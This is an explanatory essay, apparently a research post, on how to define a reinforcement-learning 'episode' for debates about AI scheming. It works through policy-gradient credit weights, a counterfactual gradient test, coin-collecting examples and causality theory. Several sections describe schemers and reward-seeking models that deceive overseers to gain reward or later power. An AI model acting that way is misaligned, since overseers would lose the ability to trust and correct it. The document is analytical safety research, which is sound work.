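# The counterfactual gradient definition of a training episode and its ambiguities

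## What training rewards, and why "episode" needs a definition

In reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by trial and error, an episode is a stretch of activity that developers treat as one unit, such as a game, a conversation, or an attempt at a coding task. The unit matters to the AI safety debate about scheming, the possibility that a model performs well in training because doing so will help it gain power later. Arguments about scheming depend on whether a model cares about outcomes "beyond the episode", which is unclear unless we define where the episode ends. Training applies a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the model's internal numbers, to make an action more or less likely. One such definition, the counterfactual gradient definition or gradient test, counts a consequence of an action as within the episode if changing that consequence would have changed the gradient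 applied to the action. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a less precise version of this idea "causal sensitivity".

### How a policy gradient changes a model

In each situation, a language model or game-playing agent assigns a probability to every available action, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. These probabilities, across all situations, make up the model's policy. A policy gradient method changes the policy by first running the model on a task from prompt to final output, which is called a rollout. Rewards are numbers given during the rollout or at its end, and the training software uses them to compute a credit weight for each action. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that actions with a positive weight become more probable in similar situations and actions with a negative weight become less probable. The process repeats with new rollouts from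 the updated model.

In symbols, an action aₜ that the model took in situation sₜ contributes this much to the update:

gₜ = wₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gave to the action, ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability, and wₜ is the credit weight. The direction depends only on the model, the situation and the action. Later events affect the update only through wₜ, at least in this simplest form of the method. So, to a first approximation, a later event influenced the update to an action if it influenced wₜ.

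That number starts from rewards, which can come from several sources. In chess, the reward can be the result of the game. For language models, Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes training against a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check, from training against a learned judge, called a reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers collect human preferences between outputs, train a reward model on them, and then use it to score what the language model produces. Some setups combine both sources. In Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, a simplified coding agent's reward on each episode is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward-model score.

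The most basic credit weight is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow an action. An example in *Policy Gradients*, the slides of a 2026 Stanford lecture, shows why the sum should exclude earlier rewards. A simulated humanoid earns reward for forward velocity, and in one run it takes a large step backwards and then a small step forwards, so its total reward is negative. Weighting every action by that total would make the forward step less likely as well as the backward one. But an action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the sum for each action can begin at that action.

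Many algorithms also discount rewards, shrinking each one by a fixed factor for every step of delay. Distant rewards count for less, but discounting does not cut them off. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 percent of its full value.

Raw returns are noisy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty of policy gradients: the gradient is easy to write down and hard to estimate well from a limited number of rollouts. The Stanford slides have the humanoid again, now in four runs in which it falls forwards, stumbles forwards, walks and runs. All four earn positive reward, so all four become more likely, the fall included. Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Subtracting their average, 3, gives weights of −2, −1, 0 and +3, and now the update discourages the fall and the stumble. The subtracted reference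 value is a baseline, and the difference between the return and the baseline is the advantage:

wₜ = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ) − b

A constant baseline does not change the gradient on average over many samples. It can reduce the noise.

An average over all runs is a crude baseline, since some situations are promising whatever the model does next. Many systems therefore train a critic, a model that predicts the total future reward from a given state. The advantage then measures how much more reward an action leads to than the policy would be expected to earn from that state (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains its critic alongside the model. Instead of training a critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several completions of the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each completion's reward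 and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned baseline with one computed inside the group.

One way to define the end of an episode is by n, the last index of the sum in the formula for wₜ. The developer chooses n. If the sum stops at the end of each chess game, no reward from game 12 counts toward the return of a move in game 11. But events after game 11 might still affect that move's weight in another way, such as through b, and n alone doesn't show whether they can.

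### Scheming and goals beyond the episode

Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that seeks high reward in training as a way to get power later, for itself or other AIs. He names three prerequisites. The model must have situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model in training and roughly what the training rewards. It must have a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about outcomes after the episode ends. And it must believe that getting reward now will serve that goal by putting it or other AIs in a stronger position. Carlsmith considers a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better-than-human model that developers trained with baseline methods on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. His gut estimate is about a 25 percent chance that such a model would be performing well substantially as a way to get power later.

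The definition specifies a beyond-episode goal to distinguish these models from a similar kind that seeks only reward on the current episode, which Carlsmith calls a reward-on-the-episode seeker. This kind of model also understands its training and may deceive its overseers if doing so increases its reward. On the same coding task, both kinds may write the same code and pass the same tests, so a developer could not tell them apart from the transcript alone. They behave differently when immediate reward conflicts with some later outcome, or when a developer offers the model something in exchange for honesty. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post, explains that a model that places no value on future episodes loses nothing it values if it isn't deployed, so it has no motive to hide its goals in order to be deployed.

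That post also gives estimates that depend on where the episode ends, since moving the boundary would reclassify some models. For near-future models that seek reward, it tentatively puts 55 percent on the on-episode kind and 45 percent on the beyond-episode kind, split into 25 percent for models that protect their goals from training and 20 percent for models that do not. The post describes on-episode reward as reward that reinforces the model's current action in reinforcement learning. This is close in spirit to the gradient test, but it leaves open what "reinforces" covers. For example, a reward from one rollout can shift the baseline for another, and it is not obvious whether that should count.

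The episode's boundary also matters to the case against expecting scheming. One of Carlsmith's reasons for comfort is that training acts against a beyond-episode goal whenever the goal leads the model to give up reward on the episode. This holds only if the episode is the span over which training applies pressure. If a developer called each coding subtask an episode but computed its reward from the state of the whole project ten subtasks later, a model that worked to make later subtasks easier would earn more. Training would then push the model to look past the subtask, and anyone who relied on the developer's label would believe that no such pressure existed.

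Some definitions of scheming need no such boundary. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines strategic deception and scheming together as behavior in which a model misleads, obscures its capabilities and covertly pursues misaligned goals. This definition includes no time horizon. It suits behavioral tests, but a deceptive reward-on-the-episode seeker and a deceptive schemer can both meet it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes schemers from fitness-seekers by where their goals sit in a causal chain. A schemer wants something that would follow from having influence over how the deployed AI behaves, whereas a fitness-seeker wants the influence itself or something just upstream of it. Carlsmith's definition has an advantage over both for studying training because it ties the goal to the pressures that a training process applies, but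 it requires specifying how far those pressures reach.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Carlsmith separates two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is the natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, usually because they give reward at the end of it. A developer who trains a chess program might call one game an episode, and one who trains a chatbot on human feedback might use one conversation with a user. This concept doesn't specify how training shapes the model. Carlsmith notes that the definitions he found in the reinforcement learning literature are not much help either. They define an episode as something like the states between an initial state and a terminal one, without specifying what makes a state initial or terminal.

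The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. Its length depends on the training process, not on what developers call an "episode". Carlsmith describes it, roughly, as the time horizon of the consequences that affect the model's gradients for its behavior on a given input. His term "beyond-episode goal" always refers to this kind of episode.

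The two often coincide. If the environment resets after every chess game, the reward comes at the end of each game, and nothing the program does in one game can affect the next, then the game is a reasonable guess at the incentivized episode, though still a guess. Carlsmith's example of a bad guess concerns language models that learn to predict text. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, the internal results computed at one token (a word or piece of a word) feed into the predictions of later tokens. Training therefore adjusts the early computation partly according to how the later predictions turn out. Someone who called the prediction of a single token an episode would be wrong to conclude that training never pressures the model to prepare for later tokens.

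Carlsmith gives an upper bound on the length of the incentivized episode that requires almost no knowledge of the algorithm. Suppose a training run starts on January 1, 2023 and ends on July 1, 2023. No gradient in that run could respond to consequences that came more than six months after an action, because training had ended by then. So the incentivized episode is at most six months long. The limit is tighter for most actions. An action on June 1 has one month of consequences that could affect its gradient, and an action on the last day has hardly any. The true length can be far shorter than this limit, as when training rewards only the gold coins collected within ten minutes of an action.

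The bound holds because effects come after their causes, provided we exclude, as Carlsmith does, feedback based on someone's prediction of a consequence. It is very loose, but it rules out, for instance, that the training run directly pressured the model to care about the state of the world in 2030.

Training may still produce a model that cares about what happens after the episode. The same ten-minute training could produce a model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time, since that goal may earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. Carlsmith compares this to human evolution, which never selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years ahead but still produced some who plan that far. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pressures the model to optimize. A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, must have goals that extend beyond it.

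Carlsmith's account gets harder to apply when a long-term goal earns more reward than a short-term one. A goal of "gold coins over all time" might be simpler for the model to represent than one with a ten-minute limit, which might leave it more capacity for collecting coins. Or a company might want a model that optimizes for long-term profit, and so reward it today for choices that look profitable over years. In both cases Carlsmith grants that it is natural to say that training "directly pressures" the model toward the long-term goal. He still classifies the goal as beyond-episode, because the distant coins and profits do not themselves affect the gradients. He uses "causal sensitivity" to refer to a sequence in which the model acts, the action leads to some number of coins, and the software then applies a gradient that depends on that number.

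He does not specify exactly how to draw that line. In the report's summary he writes that he has no "precise technical definition", and in the longer discussion he says that giving one might get tricky, encourages others to try for greater precision and declines to attempt it himself. He also worries that readers will confuse the two meanings of "episode" and take unwarranted comfort from a short intuitive episode. He sensibly advises looking closely at the details of the training process and running experiments, but he does not explain what to look for.

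The gradient test is an attempt to supply that definition. It starts with a single action in an actual run and one consequence of that action, such as the model's code passing a test an hour later or a user coming back the next day. The question is whether the gradient for that action would have been different if that consequence had been different.

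## The counterfactual test, step by step

To apply the gradient test, begin with the rule that the training software uses to update the model. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, give this rule for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method:

θ ← θ + α · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, α is a step size that the developer chooses, and Gₜ is the return. The software can compute Gₜ only once someone has decided where the episode ends. The gradient test instead starts from the update rule, with whatever credit weight wₜ the software uses in place of Gₜ, and determines how far the episode extends.

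1. Pick one action aₜ from one rollout and write down the part of the update that belongs to it, wₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).
2. Name a possible consequence C, the value c that it had, and another value c′ that it might have had.
3. Check that the action affects C. Would C have been different if the model had taken some other action open to it in that situation?
4. Check that C affects the weight. Recompute wₜ with C set to c′, letting whatever depends on C change with it and holding the rest fixed.

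If C passes both checks, it is within the episode for that action. In symbols, for some available action a′:

C(aₜ) ≠ C(a′) and wₜ(C = c) ≠ wₜ(C = c′)

The original wording refers to the gradient, but step 4 compares the weights wₜ because C can change the gradient only through them. Comparing weights also avoids a false negative. If the model gives an action a probability very close to 1, ∇ log π is close to zero because the action can hardly become more probable. Changing the weight then barely changes the gradient, so every consequence of such an action would seem to fall outside the episode.

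PPO needs care for a similar reason. It takes several gradient steps on the same batch of rollouts, and at each step it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The standard objective, which *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out, clips this ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. At the first step the ratio is 1 and the gradient is again wₜ · ∇ log π. Suppose the clipping limit is 20 percent, the advantage is positive, and earlier steps have already made the action 25 percent more probable. The gradient for that action is then zero, and it stays zero even if a change in C raises the advantage from 3 to 4. Comparing the weights, or the gradients at the first step, avoids this problem.

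### A ten-minute reward window

We can work through Carlsmith's example of training on the gold coins collected within ten minutes by adding some numbers. At minute 0, the model can either grab, which yields 5 coins at once, or invest, which yields 3 coins at minute 8 and 20 more at minute 15. The software adds up the coins that arrive by minute 10 and subtracts no baseline, so the weight on grabbing is 5 and the weight on investing is 3.

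In a rollout where the model invested, its choice affected both payoffs, since neither would have arrived if it had grabbed. If the minute-8 payoff is changed from 3 coins to 6, the weight on investing rises from 3 to 6, so that payoff is within-episode. If the minute-15 payoff is changed from 20 coins to none, or to 2,000, the weight stays at 3, so that payoff is beyond-episode.

To see what training does with these weights, let a single parameter h set the probability of investing, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). The gradient of log π with respect to h is then 1 − p for investing and −p for grabbing. At p = 0.5, leaving out the step size, an update after investing pushes h up by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and an update after grabbing pushes it down by 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The model does each half the time, so the average push is −0.5, toward grabbing. For any p, the average push is

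p(1 − p) × (w_invest − w_grab)

A single update after investing makes investing more probable, because its weight, 3, is positive. Training favors grabbing only because updates after grabbing are larger. If the window lasted twenty minutes, the weight on investing would be 23 and the average push at p = 0.5 would be +4.5, toward investing.

A developer could measure the ten minutes in two ways. If the window runs from minute 0 to minute 10 of the rollout, the 20 coins at minute 15 don't affect the weight on any action. If the ten minutes start after each action, each action has its own window. Suppose thieves will take the investment unless the model guards it at minute 6. The 20 coins arrive nine minutes after the guarding and fifteen minutes after the investing, so they raise only the weight on guarding. Training would then teach the model to guard investments, but would still teach it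 to grab when it could invest.

An event can also matter after the window closes. Suppose the software logs the coin count at minute 10 but computes the update at minute 60, and a reviewer can strike coins from the log in between. If a complaint at minute 20 about the investment leads the reviewer to strike the 3 coins, the weight on investing falls to 0, so the complaint is within-episode. Carlsmith warns developers that going back to edit rewards can accidentally extend the episode, because it gives a model reason to protect the stored number.

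### Why the action must affect the consequence

Many events change an action's weight even though the action did not cause them. Suppose every player gets 2 extra coins at minute 6, whatever they did at minute 0. The weight on investing is 5 with those coins and 3 without them, so the coins affect the gradient, but the model would have received them even if it had not invested. In the Stanford slides' humanoid example, if the weight is the run's total reward, the backward step lowers the weight on the later forward step, even though the forward step did not cause the backward one. Under GRPO's group normalization, rewards from other rollouts also change the weight.

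*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal version of the two checks using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows show what affects what, with nodes for an agent's decision and for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. In one example, a system recommends posts and its utility is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarizing posts to make the user click more predictably.

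Everitt and colleagues use a nested counterfactual to isolate the route through opinions. They consider how many clicks the default post would get if the user held the opinions that a different post would have produced. Only the opinions change in this comparison, so any difference in clicks must come through them. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), explains that the decision cannot influence a variable if no path leads from the decision to it, and that the agent can never gain utility by intervening on a variable if no path leads from that variable to utility.

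The gradient test can use this construction with the credit weight in place of utility. Here w(C(a′)) is the weight that the actual action would have received if C had taken the value it would have taken under another action a′. If w(C(a′)) differs from the actual weight, C carries credit back to the action.

This is stricter than passing steps 3 and 4 separately. Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 1 if at least 20 tests pass and 0 otherwise, and one of its edits raises the number of passing tests from 10 to 12. The edit affects the number of passing tests, and changing that number from 12 to 20 would change the weight, so the number passes both checks. But without the edit, 10 tests would have passed and the reward would still have been 0. A simple fix is to let c′ in step 2 take only values that some available action would have produced.

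Everitt and colleagues ask what an optimal policy would do in a decision problem, whereas the gradient test concerns one update to a policy that may be far from optimal. But a missing path is informative in both frameworks. A developer can trace which logged values reach the code that computes wₜ, and anything with no path to that code is beyond-episode, whatever its size. In the coin example, the minute-15 payoff has no such path.

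### A changed gradient without an incentive

There is also a mathematical reason to require that the action affect C. Suppose some amount k enters the weight of every action the model might take in situation s, and k is the same whichever action it takes. Averaged over the model's possible actions, k contributes

Σₐ π(a | s) · k · ∇ log π(a | s) = k · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = k · ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = k · ∇1 = 0

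The first step uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so the two factors of π cancel. The last step holds because the action probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. Sutton and Barto use this argument to show that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged, and they note that the baseline may be random as long as it does not vary with the action. If k is random, it must be independent of the action given s.

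The 2 extra coins at minute 6 are an example of k. At p = 0.5, they change an update's push from 1.5 to 2.5 after investing and from −2.5 to −3.5 after grabbing, but the average stays at −0.5. So an event can change the gradient for an action even though training doesn't, on average, tend to make the model bring that event about. The humanoid's earlier rewards are another example, because they are already settled when the model picks its next step. Dropping them from the sum reduces noise without changing the average update.

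The proof also clarifies what "affects" should mean in step 3. The step should compare the action with others that the model might have taken in the same situation, and ignore the imaginary case in which it does nothing. Suppose grabbing and investing both ring a bell that earns 4 coins, and the model has no third option. The model's action causes the bell to ring in the ordinary sense, but the 4 coins enter both weights equally, so they cancel.

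Cancellation helps with a puzzle that Carlsmith leaves open. He imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent, and he treats one day as the intuitive episode. An agent that always gave would earn 10 a day after the first day, and one that always took would earn 1 a day. On a good day, when yesterday's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 if it gives and 11 if it takes. On a bad day, it gets 0 if it gives and 1 if it takes. Carlsmith thinks simple policy gradients push the agent toward taking on both kinds of day, though he calls his understanding hazy. But in a footnote to *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023), a separately posted section of his report, he considers an algorithm that updates more strongly when reward exceeds expectations. Good days bring better rewards than expected, so policies that lead to good days might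 get extra reinforcement, at least at first.

Suppose the agent gives half the time, half the days are good, and the baseline is the average reward, 5.5. The weights are then:

| | Weight on giving | Weight on taking |
|---|---|---|
| Good day | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| Bad day | −5.5 | −4.5 |

Giving on a good day does make the agent more likely to give, as Carlsmith says, but taking on a good day has an even larger weight. The weight for giving minus the weight for taking is −1 on either kind of day, so the average push on the probability of giving is −p(1 − p) on both, or −0.25 at p = 0.5. Yesterday's gift is already settled when the agent draws today's action, so it cancels like any other k. A short run could still drift toward giving by chance.

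This answer depends on which expected reward the algorithm subtracts. Carlsmith gives separate expected rewards of 5 for giving and 6 for taking. If the software subtracted those, every weight would be +5 on a good day and −5 on a bad day, and the average push would be zero. The proof doesn't cover that case, because the subtracted amount varies with the action. It also doesn't cover learners that work differently. In experiments Carlsmith cites from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), a form of Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate in a similar dilemma.

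### One action and its own gradient

The daily dilemma also shows why the test must concern a single action and not a kind of action. If the agent gives on Monday, Tuesday's agent gets 10 units. If the agent gives again on Tuesday, those 10 units raise the weight on Tuesday's gift, which did not cause them. Nothing that happens on Tuesday affects the weight on Monday's gift. If we treated both gifts as one action, we would find that the consequences of giving change the gradient applied to giving, and might wrongly conclude that the episode lasts at least two days.

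The gradient test as worded refers to the gradient applied to "that action", so it concerns a single occurrence. One might object that training shapes kinds of action, since a model uses the same parameters every time it decides whether to give. Carlsmith describes a tempting argument of this form, which doesn't hold for simple policy gradients: if a pattern of thought leads the model to give up reward today for more reward tomorrow, training will reinforce it overall. The extra reward tomorrow adds to the weight of whatever the model does tomorrow, so on average it favors neither giving nor taking.

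A related mistake is to confuse the gradient for one action with the whole update. Each training step combines gradients for many actions, and later steps build on the result. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) treats individual records in a batch of rollouts as the atomic units of a PPO update. Within one round of training, it scores each record by comparing the record's gradient with the gradient of a target such as expected return, and a positive score means the record helped.

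Liu and colleagues include effects on later rounds. They define the influence of one use of one sample as the change in the final model when they remove that use and replay the rest of training. The result changes because later updates start from different parameters and because the altered policy collects different data. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, some samples that steadied the lander looked harmful within a single round but helped in the long run. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for samples from late in an episode.

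Liu and colleagues then tested how well such scores predict what happens when developers remove data and retrain. Over two rounds of training on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, the correlations between predicted and observed effects were 0.19 and 0.22 for their method, and 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that uses only local gradients. All four are weak, and the uncertainty on the 0.06 is larger than the figure itself, but an action's own gradient seems to predict poorly how that action changes the finished model.

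Applying the counterfactual to the finished model instead, by asking whether its parameters would have been different if C had been different, would leave the test with almost no boundary. Suppose the 20 coins from minute 15 appear in the balance that the model sees at the start of its next rollout. The model may then act differently, which changes the next update and so the final parameters. Nearly anything that affected later training data would count as within-episode, and the episode would stretch to the end of the run, which is the upper bound that Carlsmith already gives. But none of those later updates would reward the original investment for its late payoff, because the weights in those updates apply to other actions. Using the action's own gradient keeps a useful boundary, although it does not predict where training ends up.

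### How much a consequence counts

With discounting, the episode fades out. If the discount is 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps after an action enters the return at 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, of its value. Twenty coins at that distance add 0.13 to the weight, and it would take about 760 to match 5 coins now. A strict yes-or-no test still puts the distant reward within the episode, because changing it changes the weight. At long enough distances, rounding error determines the result. If the software stores about seven significant digits, adding a coin from 1,700 steps away to a return of 1 doesn't change the stored number. It would be odd for the length of an episode to depend on how a computer stores numbers.

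It is more informative to measure the size and direction of the effect:

S(C) = E[wₜ | C set to c′] − E[wₜ | C set to c]

E is an average over anything else that is left to chance, such as random rewards. A positive S means that changing C from c to c′ raises the expected weight on the action, and a negative S means that it lowers it. For investing in the ten-minute example, with c as the case where the event is absent and c′ as the case where it is present, the measure gives:

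| Event | Does investing affect it? | S |
|---|---|---|
| 3 coins at minute 8 | Yes | +3 |
| A fine of 4 coins at minute 9, for investors only | Yes | −4 |
| 20 coins at minute 15 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 coins at minute 6, for every player | No | +2 |

Step 3 is still necessary even with a measure, because the coins every player receives have a positive S but create no incentive to invest.

The absolute size of S means little, so the useful comparison is between different consequences of the same action. Multiplying every reward by ten and dividing the step size by ten would leave the REINFORCE updates the same. Sutton and Barto's full algorithm for discounted rewards also multiplies each update by the discount raised to the power t, where t is the number of steps since the start. With a discount of 0.99, even an immediate reward for an action at step 500 changes the gradient by only 0.007 times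 as much as it would at step 0.

To find the direction of training, c should be what the alternative action would have produced and c′ what the actual action produced. If we leave out the fine, investing instead of grabbing gains 3 coins at minute 8 (+3) and gives up 5 coins at minute 0 (−5). The minute-15 payoff contributes nothing. The total is −2, which equals w_invest − w_grab, the difference that pushed the model toward grabbing.

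The contributions add up this simply because the return is the sum of the coins. With the coding agent's threshold of 20 tests, S depends on the values chosen. It is 0 if the number of passing tests goes from 12 to 15, and +1 if it goes from 12 to 20.

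## Choosing the alternative case, including when rewards are random

The coding agent's threshold of 20 tests shows that the gradient test's answer can depend on what we change a consequence to. It can also depend on what else we let change with it and on how we treat chance. These choices can determine whether an event falls inside the episode.

### The alternative value

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its program finishes within 2 seconds and 0 otherwise. It picks a fast algorithm, which takes 1.2 seconds. A medium algorithm would have taken 1.5 seconds and a slow one 3 seconds. Changing the running time from 1.2 to 1.5 seconds leaves the weight at 1, but changing it to 3 seconds lowers the weight to 0. The agent could have produced either running time by picking a different algorithm, so limiting c′ to values that an available action would have produced does not determine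 which one to use.

We could count the running time as within-episode if any available action would have changed the weight through it. This test includes too much for language models, because they give almost every string of text some tiny probability. The agent could have written a program that never finishes, and compared with that alternative, the running time of any working program makes a difference to the weight.

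It is more informative to weigh each alternative by how likely the model is to choose it. Suppose the model picks the fast algorithm with probability 0.5, the medium one with probability 0.3 and the slow one with probability 0.2. Its average reward is 0.8, and the fast algorithm beats that average by 0.2. A policy gradient makes the same comparison. If the policy has a separate adjustable score for each action, the average push on an action's score is

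π(a | s) × (expected weight on a − average weight over all actions)

For the fast algorithm, the gap is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the model picked the slow algorithm only, say, once in a thousand times, the gap would be 0.001. The running time would still pass a yes-or-no test, but training would have little effect on it.

### What changes along with the consequence

Suppose the agent saves a helper file at minute 3 and needs it at minute 30 to pass the final test. The grader reads only the result of that test. Without the file, the agent would fail, so training favors saving it. The effects of C therefore have to change with C, as step 4 of the procedure requires. If we deleted the file but held every later event fixed, including the test result, the weight wouldn't change, and nothing except the logged result could ever be within-episode.

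It is less obvious what to do about the causes of C. If the file is missing at minute 4, the agent may never have saved it, or the disk may have failed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) compares two ways of imagining such a change. An interventional counterfactual changes the event directly and leaves its causes as they were. A backtracking counterfactual keeps the causal laws intact and changes earlier conditions so that they lead to the changed event.

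Their example has three quantities:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

The U's are background factors that nobody observes directly. Suppose that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₂ must be 1 and U₃ must be −1. We want to know what Z would have been if Y had been 3. On the interventional reading, we keep the background factors, replace the equation for Y with Y = 3, and recompute Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. On the backtracking reading, X and U₂ must now add up to 3, which they can do in infinitely many ways. Raising only U₂ gives Z = 3, raising only X gives Z = 4, and raising both to 1.5 gives Z = 3.5.

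If Y is a consequence of an action and Z is the credit weight, backtracking gives no single answer. It also removes Carlsmith's upper bound on the length of the incentivized episode. Suppose an agent writes careless code that earns a low reward in June, training ends in July, and the code crashes in December. Without the crash, the code would probably have been better, and better code would have earned more in June. Under backtracking, removing the December crash therefore changes the June weight, even though no signal could travel from December to June. Backtracking may also replace the agent's action with a different one, which leaves no gradient for the original action to compare.

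The gradient test should therefore use interventional counterfactuals, which do not backtrack. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that backtracking counterfactuals suit diagnosis and non-backtracking ones suit questions about whether one thing causes another. We should specify which kind we mean, because they also cite psychological experiments in which people switched between the two depending on context. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes a formal framework that captures causality with backtracking if the background conditions may change and without it if they may not.

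Training logs can mislead in much the same way as backtracking. Suppose the three background factors in the example are independent and standard normal. Z then averages 4.5 in cases where Y happens to be 3, but 3 if someone sets Y to 3. The logged cases have a higher average because Y tends to be high when X is high, and X also raises Z directly. A developer who compares rollouts in which C happened with rollouts in which it didn't may therefore overestimate how much C affects the weight.

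### Which policy, and what happens to later training

Some of an action's effects depend on what the model does later. In the coin example with a twenty-minute window, a guarded investment pays 23 coins in total, and thieves take an unguarded one before it pays anything. If the model guards an investment 10 percent of the time early in training, the expected weight on investing is 0.1 × 23 = 2.3, less than the 5 coins from grabbing. If it later learns to guard 90 percent of the time, the expected weight rises to 20.7. Because the policy has changed, training now encourages investing instead of discouraging it, even though the environment is the same.

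To find the pressure on a particular action, we should use the policy that produced its rollout. We would use the finished model's policy to find which pressures would act if training continued. Using it for an early action would suggest that training favored investing at a time when it favored grabbing.

A changed consequence might also lead to a different update, a different model and different rollouts in the next round. We could hold those later rollouts fixed or generate new ones. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, studies a closely related problem, where the change is to how strongly the learner updates on one observation. The altered learner either goes through the same later data, which is called replay, or collects new data for itself. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even for a learner that makes only two choices between two options.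 Replay can make a bad experience look harmful even though it steered the learner toward better data in the next round. In general, even the replay results for every possible log are not enough to recover the effect with newly collected data. The gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the policy never gets close to certain about which option to choose.

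If the software finalizes the weight before the next update, no later rollout can change it, so the choice of alternative case doesn't affect an action's own gradient.

### When two causes are redundant

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 if a program passes its unit tests or a reviewer approves it, and both happen. If only one had happened, the reward would still have been 1, so the weight would have been the same. Both events therefore seem to fall outside the episode, even though nothing else produced the reward.

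Lawyers call this kind of comparison the "but-for" test, and it is well known to have trouble with redundant causes. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes. Either would have been enough, so the test counts neither as a cause. The definitions Halpern developed with Judea Pearl fix this by letting us compare cases under an additional supposition. Under the original 2001 definition and its 2005 update, we may suppose that the lightning never struck. The match then makes the difference between a fire and no fire, so it is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the lightning.

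Halpern's 2015 version lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Since the lightning did strike, we cannot suppose that it didn't, so the match alone is not a cause. The match and the lightning together are a cause, and each is part of it. In the grader example, the passed tests and the approval would likewise be within-episode as a pair.

Holding variables at their actual values helps more when one cause prevents another from operating. Suppose the software runs the tests first and consults the reviewer only if they fail. The tests pass, so nobody asks the reviewer, who would have approved. By the but-for test, passing the tests again made no difference. Under the 2015 definition, we can hold fixed the fact that no approval reached the grader. If the tests had then failed, the reward would have been 0, so passing them is a cause, but the reviewer's willingness to approve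 is not. This pattern is called preemption. Preemption and overdetermination, in which two causes are each sufficient, are the standard test cases in this literature, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses both in its synthetic evaluation.

One of the repair's several drawbacks is that the answer depends on which variables we include. Halpern shows that the match becomes a cause by itself if we add three variables to the forest example: whether the fire came from the match alone, from the lightning alone, or from both. This is because we can now hold "match alone" and "lightning alone" at their actual value, no, and removing the match then leaves no fire. He considers this a feature, since including those variables suggests that we care how the fire started. But it is awkward for a training run, because a developer could log the grader's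 decision in one field or in three without changing a single update, and the length of the episode shouldn't depend on that.

Under these definitions, an action can also be a cause of reward when the model has no incentive to take it. Halpern describes a case where a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives, and would also have survived if neither had acted. Under all three versions, the antidote is a cause of survival, because the victim would die if we held the poison fixed and removed the antidote. Similarly, in training, an agent might add an input check to its program, prompting a tester to send a malformed input that the check catches. The reward is 1 with the check, and it would have been 1 without it because the tester would have sent an ordinary input. The check is a cause of the reward under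 the definitions, but training does not favor adding it. Halpern's remedy is to rule out suppositions that are too abnormal, which requires a further judgment about what is normal.

Applying these definitions can also take too much computation. Under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) places the 2005 version in a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. If a grader has ten other variables, there are only 1,024 sets of them to hold fixed, and a computer can try them all. With a hundred variables there are about 10³⁰ sets, which is too many to try.

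Even when the definitions give a sensible answer, that answer is only yes or no. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 is enough, the 2015 version counts the two together as a cause, but neither alone. If it takes 80, that version counts only A, whereas under the earlier versions, whether B is a cause depends on what other amounts A could have dumped. Halpern suggests using degrees of responsibility and blame in such cases, which can take uncertainty into account.

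Averaging has a similar effect on the gradient test. Suppose the reviewer approves 90 percent of programs, whether or not they pass the tests. A program that passes gets an expected weight of 1, and one that fails gets 0.9, so passing raises the expected weight by 0.1. If the reviewer approved everything, passing would add nothing, and the but-for answer would be right about the incentive, because an agent that neglected the tests would lose no reward.

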